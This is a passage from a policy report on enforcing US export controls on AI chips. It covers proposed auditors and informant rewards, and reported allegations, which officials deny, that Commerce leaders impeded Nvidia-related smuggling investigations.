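BIS could accredit independent auditors to inspect data centres and exporters' customer checks at the exporters' expense. No such system exists yet. Auditors would need to know what each site is supposed to contain, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving them secure access to the relevant export filings. Those filings are confidential, so auditors who also worked for competing companies would be a risk.

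An auditor who depends on a company for income may hesitate to report it. BIS could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors to companies, repeating a random sample of the inspections and withdrawing accreditation after serious failures. Auditors would also lack the power to search a building or demand emails. They could confirm that 950 of 1,000 servers were present, but BIS would have to find out what happened to the other 50.

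Informants can provide evidence that auditors can't see. The tip that exposed the 232-server Thai order contained screenshots of emails, which no analysis of prices or customs data would have produced. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that two senators introduced in 2025, would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that BIS collected as a result of their information. For a penalty the size of Applied Materials', the reward would be between $25 million and $76 million.

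A reward on that scale could persuade a warehouse manager or a reseller's accountant to take a considerable risk. But an informant who exposes a penniless front company would get nothing, because BIS would collect no fine. BIS could pay a fixed minimum from a separate fund when a tip leads it to diverted chips. Rewards would also attract some false or worthless tips, which would add to investigators' work.

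### Allegations that officials impeded chip cases

More staff and better evidence will achieve little if senior officials prevent investigators from using them. On 3 December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported that cases had "died inside Commerce". Raw Story's *'This stinks to high heavens'* (2026) reports that four people familiar with BIS's enforcement arm told CBS that dozens of investigations had stalled in 2025 because of interference from Lutnick and others. One said that 50 or 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips and third-party companies were cut back after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives.

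The sources also said that frustrated investigators took cases to the FBI. A former law enforcement official said the Super Micro case began as an export enforcement case at Commerce. If so, Commerce staff found the most important case, and their department's leadership may have made it harder to pursue.

A spokesman for Lutnick called any allegation of interference "completely false". The account rests on unnamed sources, and some of the investigations may have ended because the evidence was poor. Bringing in the FBI is not suspicious in itself, since the Justice Department has to bring any criminal case and has run a joint strike force on sensitive technology with the Commerce Department since 2023. But the former official said Commerce investigators would not normally ask for a partner unless they were stuck.

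Bloomberg reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, in the summer of 2025 to ask whether BIS had played a part in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang, the Megaspeed executive. In the following weeks, BIS staff had to send all requests concerning Nvidia through Kessler.

In August 2025, according to the New York Times, Teter emailed the agents investigating Megaspeed and indicated that Kessler had authorised him to contact them. *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports a Commerce Department official's response that Kessler had not explicitly authorised the contact beforehand. When the agents told Kessler about it, the official said, he instructed them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Teter told two House committees that he had wanted to find out what was happening and whether Nvidia could provide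 information. He also testified that he did not believe he had encouraged Commerce to blacklist Megaspeed or discouraged it from doing so.

Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months after inspecting it, and the reason for the delay is harder to establish. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had urged Commerce for months to act. Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told Mollman that it would be unusual for Commerce to disregard such advice.

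A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides on additions to the Entity List by majority vote. Congress should ask whether anyone formally proposed adding Megaspeed, when the committee voted and how each department voted. If no vote took place, Congress should ask who kept the proposal off the agenda.

Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, and the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). Senator Chris Van Hollen expects to lead the subcommittee that oversees Commerce's funding from January, and has said he is prepared to withhold money from the department. If he did so without exempting BIS, the agency could lose the investigators it needs.

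Investigators' files would be better evidence than testimony. BIS should be able to list every Nvidia-related case it opened in 2025, with the date of each request for records, the official who approved or refused it and the reason for closing the case. The list would support CBS's sources if Kessler or Lutnick rejected requests that career staff had backed with serial numbers or shipping records, and would support the department if the staff themselves closed most of the cases for lack of evidence.
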